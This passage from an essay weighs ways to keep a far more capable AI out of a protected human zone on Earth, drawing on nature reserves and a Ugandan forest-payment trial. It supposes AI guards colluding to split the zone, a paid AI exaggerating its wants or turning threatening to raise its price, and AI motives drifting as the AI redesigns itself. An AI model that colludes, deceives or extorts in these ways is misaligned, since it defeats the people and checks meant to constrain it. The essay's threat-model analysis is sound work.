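People could add artificial hazards, but these would have to hurt machines much more than people. Salt water and oxygen do this slightly by corroding metal, though an AI could presumably coat its machines. Stronger hazards tend to hurt people too. Radiation, for example, damages both chips and cells. Chernobyl is a refuge for elk, but the 116,000 people who lived there had to leave. On a reserved Earth, the people being protected would also be exposed to the hazard, so making the planet dangerous enough to keep an AI out would probably defeat the purpose.

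### Guards with the strength of the intruder

To match an intruder that is a superior optimizer, the guard would have to be one too. This design holds as long as the two stay roughly equal, which is hard to sustain. If they started equal but the guard's monthly growth rate were 1 percentage point lower, after ten years the guard would have only about 30 per cent of the intruder's abilities.

The guard would also need resources comparable to the intruder's. If it ran only on the sunlight reaching Earth, it would have about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, and the intruder could use the rest. To match the intruder, the guard would have to take over a large part of the Solar System or the galaxy beyond. People would then have two enormous AIs to worry about, and Earth's safety would depend on the guard's motives.

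Guards can also change sides, like the staff whom the Kruger reserves dismissed. Two AI guards from the same company, or trained on much the same data, might have enough in common to collude. Guards with very different origins would be harder to win over, though they could still agree to split the zone between them.

### Rules that are hard to change

Requiring many independent bodies to agree before a rule can change protects mainly against legal rollback. It works only if the intruder obeys the law or someone makes it obey. A more capable AI, even a law-abiding one, would be better at persuading or paying the people who can change the rule. The design therefore weakens as the capability gap grows, but probably more slowly than guards or minefields do, because a waiting period lasts just as long for a more capable AI.

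Makers could also build the rule into the AI, so that it refused to enter even if people voted to let it in. The rule would then be much harder to undo by persuasion, but residents would have no way to correct a mistake in its wording.

### Paying landholders to leave forest standing

Some governments and charities pay landowners to keep their trees. A common doubt is that these schemes mostly pay people who would have kept the trees anyway. In *Cash for carbon*, Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017) tested one scheme in a randomized trial of 121 villages in western Uganda, 60 of which got the programme. In those 60 villages, forest owners could earn 70,000 shillings, then about $28, per hectare for each year they left their forest alone. A local charity made spot checks and paid at the end of the year.

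Satellite images taken about a year and a half into the programme showed that tree cover had fallen by 4.2 per cent in the villages with payments and by 9.1 per cent in the others. Only 32 per cent of eligible owners had joined, mostly because the rest hadn't heard of the programme or didn't understand it. Some feared it was a trick to take their land. Because the loss roughly halved with only a third of owners taking part, those who joined can't mainly have been people who would have kept their trees anyway. The researchers found no sign that owners had cut trees on nearby land instead, but they couldn't rule out more cutting farther away.

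The payments also led enrolled owners to patrol their land more and let fewer people gather firewood on it. This was probably good for the trees, but it hurt poorer neighbours who had relied on the wood.

The payment of $28 per hectare a year was close to the income owners gave up. An average owner with two hectares could earn $56 a year, compared with about $44 from selling timber and other tree products. Very few owners would have accepted that payment if gold had been found under the forest.

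The trial also did not measure what happened after the payments stopped. Jayachandran and colleagues assumed that owners would then clear land 50 per cent faster than usual until they had caught up with what they would have cleared without the payments. Under this assumption, the programme only delayed the loss, but they still valued the delay in carbon emissions at 2.4 times the programme's cost. The benefit would be 0.8 times the cost if owners caught up at once, and 14.8 times if they returned to their normal rate of clearing.

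The trial differs from the AI case because the charity paid people who legally owned the forest. Paying an AI to stay off Earth would be more like paying poachers not to poach. It would give the AI a reason to exaggerate how much it wants to enter, and perhaps to become more threatening to raise the price. An AI that optimizes better than humans do would probably be good at both.

Payment would still be useful while an AI needed things that people control. People could pay in arrears, as the charity did, and stop if the AI broke the agreement. As the capability gap grew, people would have less to offer, but the zone would be as valuable as before. Payment would therefore be one of the first designs to fail, unless a party much richer than the residents kept paying.

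### An AI that wants the zone intact

An AI's motive to leave the zone alone also raises s, but it doesn't depend on what people can fund or enforce. It is the only design that gets stronger as the AI does. An AI that wanted Earth and its inhabitants to do well could also guard the zone. The more capable it was, the better it would be at insulating its factories and spotting other intruders, and the harder it would be to trick into crossing the boundary.

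This design works only if the AI's motive to protect the zone is real, concerns the right things, and lasts. Greater capability doesn't help with any of these. If the AI cares about the wrong feature of the zone, it will protect that feature more thoroughly as it grows more capable, while damaging the rest. Its motives may also drift as it redesigns itself, which a more capable AI may do many more times than a weaker one. Evidence from parks can't show how likely these failures are, because park services have never been able to choose what poachers want. The closest human case is India's restraint at North Sentinel Island, but India also has little to gain by landing there.

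### Designs that help or undermine one another

Many of the designs work better together. Dehorned rhinos still need some rangers, but the rangers' job is easier because fewer poachers come. Payment and guarding worked well together in Uganda. An AI that received something of value each year only if Earth stayed intact would have a reason to keep other AIs away, at least until it no longer needed what it received. A large buffer gives guards time to respond, and attractive asteroids outside the zone make every other barrier easier to maintain.

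Other combinations conflict. People who gave up their computers so that no AI would fear them could no longer build a guard or offer much in trade. A zone sealed off from all machines would also have little to offer in trade. Hazards that keep machines out may also keep out medicine and rescue.

A boundary that is hard to change becomes a problem if the buffer has to grow. If the makers fixed the boundary just beyond Neptune and a new kind of industry proved harmful from twice that distance, the residents would need to move the boundary outwards quickly. The rules could make the zone easy to enlarge and hard to shrink, but anyone who had already built just outside it would object, and a strong AI might ignore the new line. It would be safer to start with a boundary that seems much too generous.

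The more serious conflict is between making the rule hard to change and respecting the residents' right to change it. Requiring two votes with a waiting period between them would ease this conflict, and so would a right to leave. Individuals could leave whenever they like, as Moravec's emigrants may, but it would be hard for any majority to open the zone to machines. Someone who wanted to live among machines could then do so without taking the reserve away from the people who stay.

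This wouldn't satisfy residents who want to stay at home and still have the benefits the machines could bring. It could also empty the zone over time, leaving few people to defend it. But a person might be able to undo a mistaken decision to leave, whereas residents may never be able to close the zone once they open it.

Some designs reduce all four of the pressures that erode parks, and others address only one:

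| Design | Encroachment | Edge effects | Weak enforcement | Legal rollback | As the gap grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the prize | Less to gain from each step | No help | Fewer guards needed | Less reason to seek one | Weakens as leftovers become worth taking |
| Choose unwanted land | Few intruders come | Helps if industry is also far away | Fewer guards needed | Less reason to seek one | For Earth, weak at first and stronger while better alternatives last |
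| Large, compact, buffered | More warning, more boundary to watch | Strong help | Spreads guards thinly | Little help | Weakens unless the buffer grows |
| Costly entry | Stops weaker intruders | No help, and may add harm | Replaces some guards | No help | Weakens |
| Guards as strong as the intruder | Strong help if they respond early | Helps if they have authority outside | Strong help | Little help | Holds only while they keep up |
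| Rule that is hard to change | Less hope of an amnesty | Can block a wider buffer | No help | Strong help | Weakens slowly |
| Payment to stay out | Helps while it exceeds the gain | Helps if the contract covers them | Can turn the payee into a guard | Less reason to seek one | Weakens |
| Motive to leave the zone intact | Strong help | Strong help if the AI cares about conditions inside | Little need for guards | AI has no wish to seek one | Strengthens if the motive is right and lasts |
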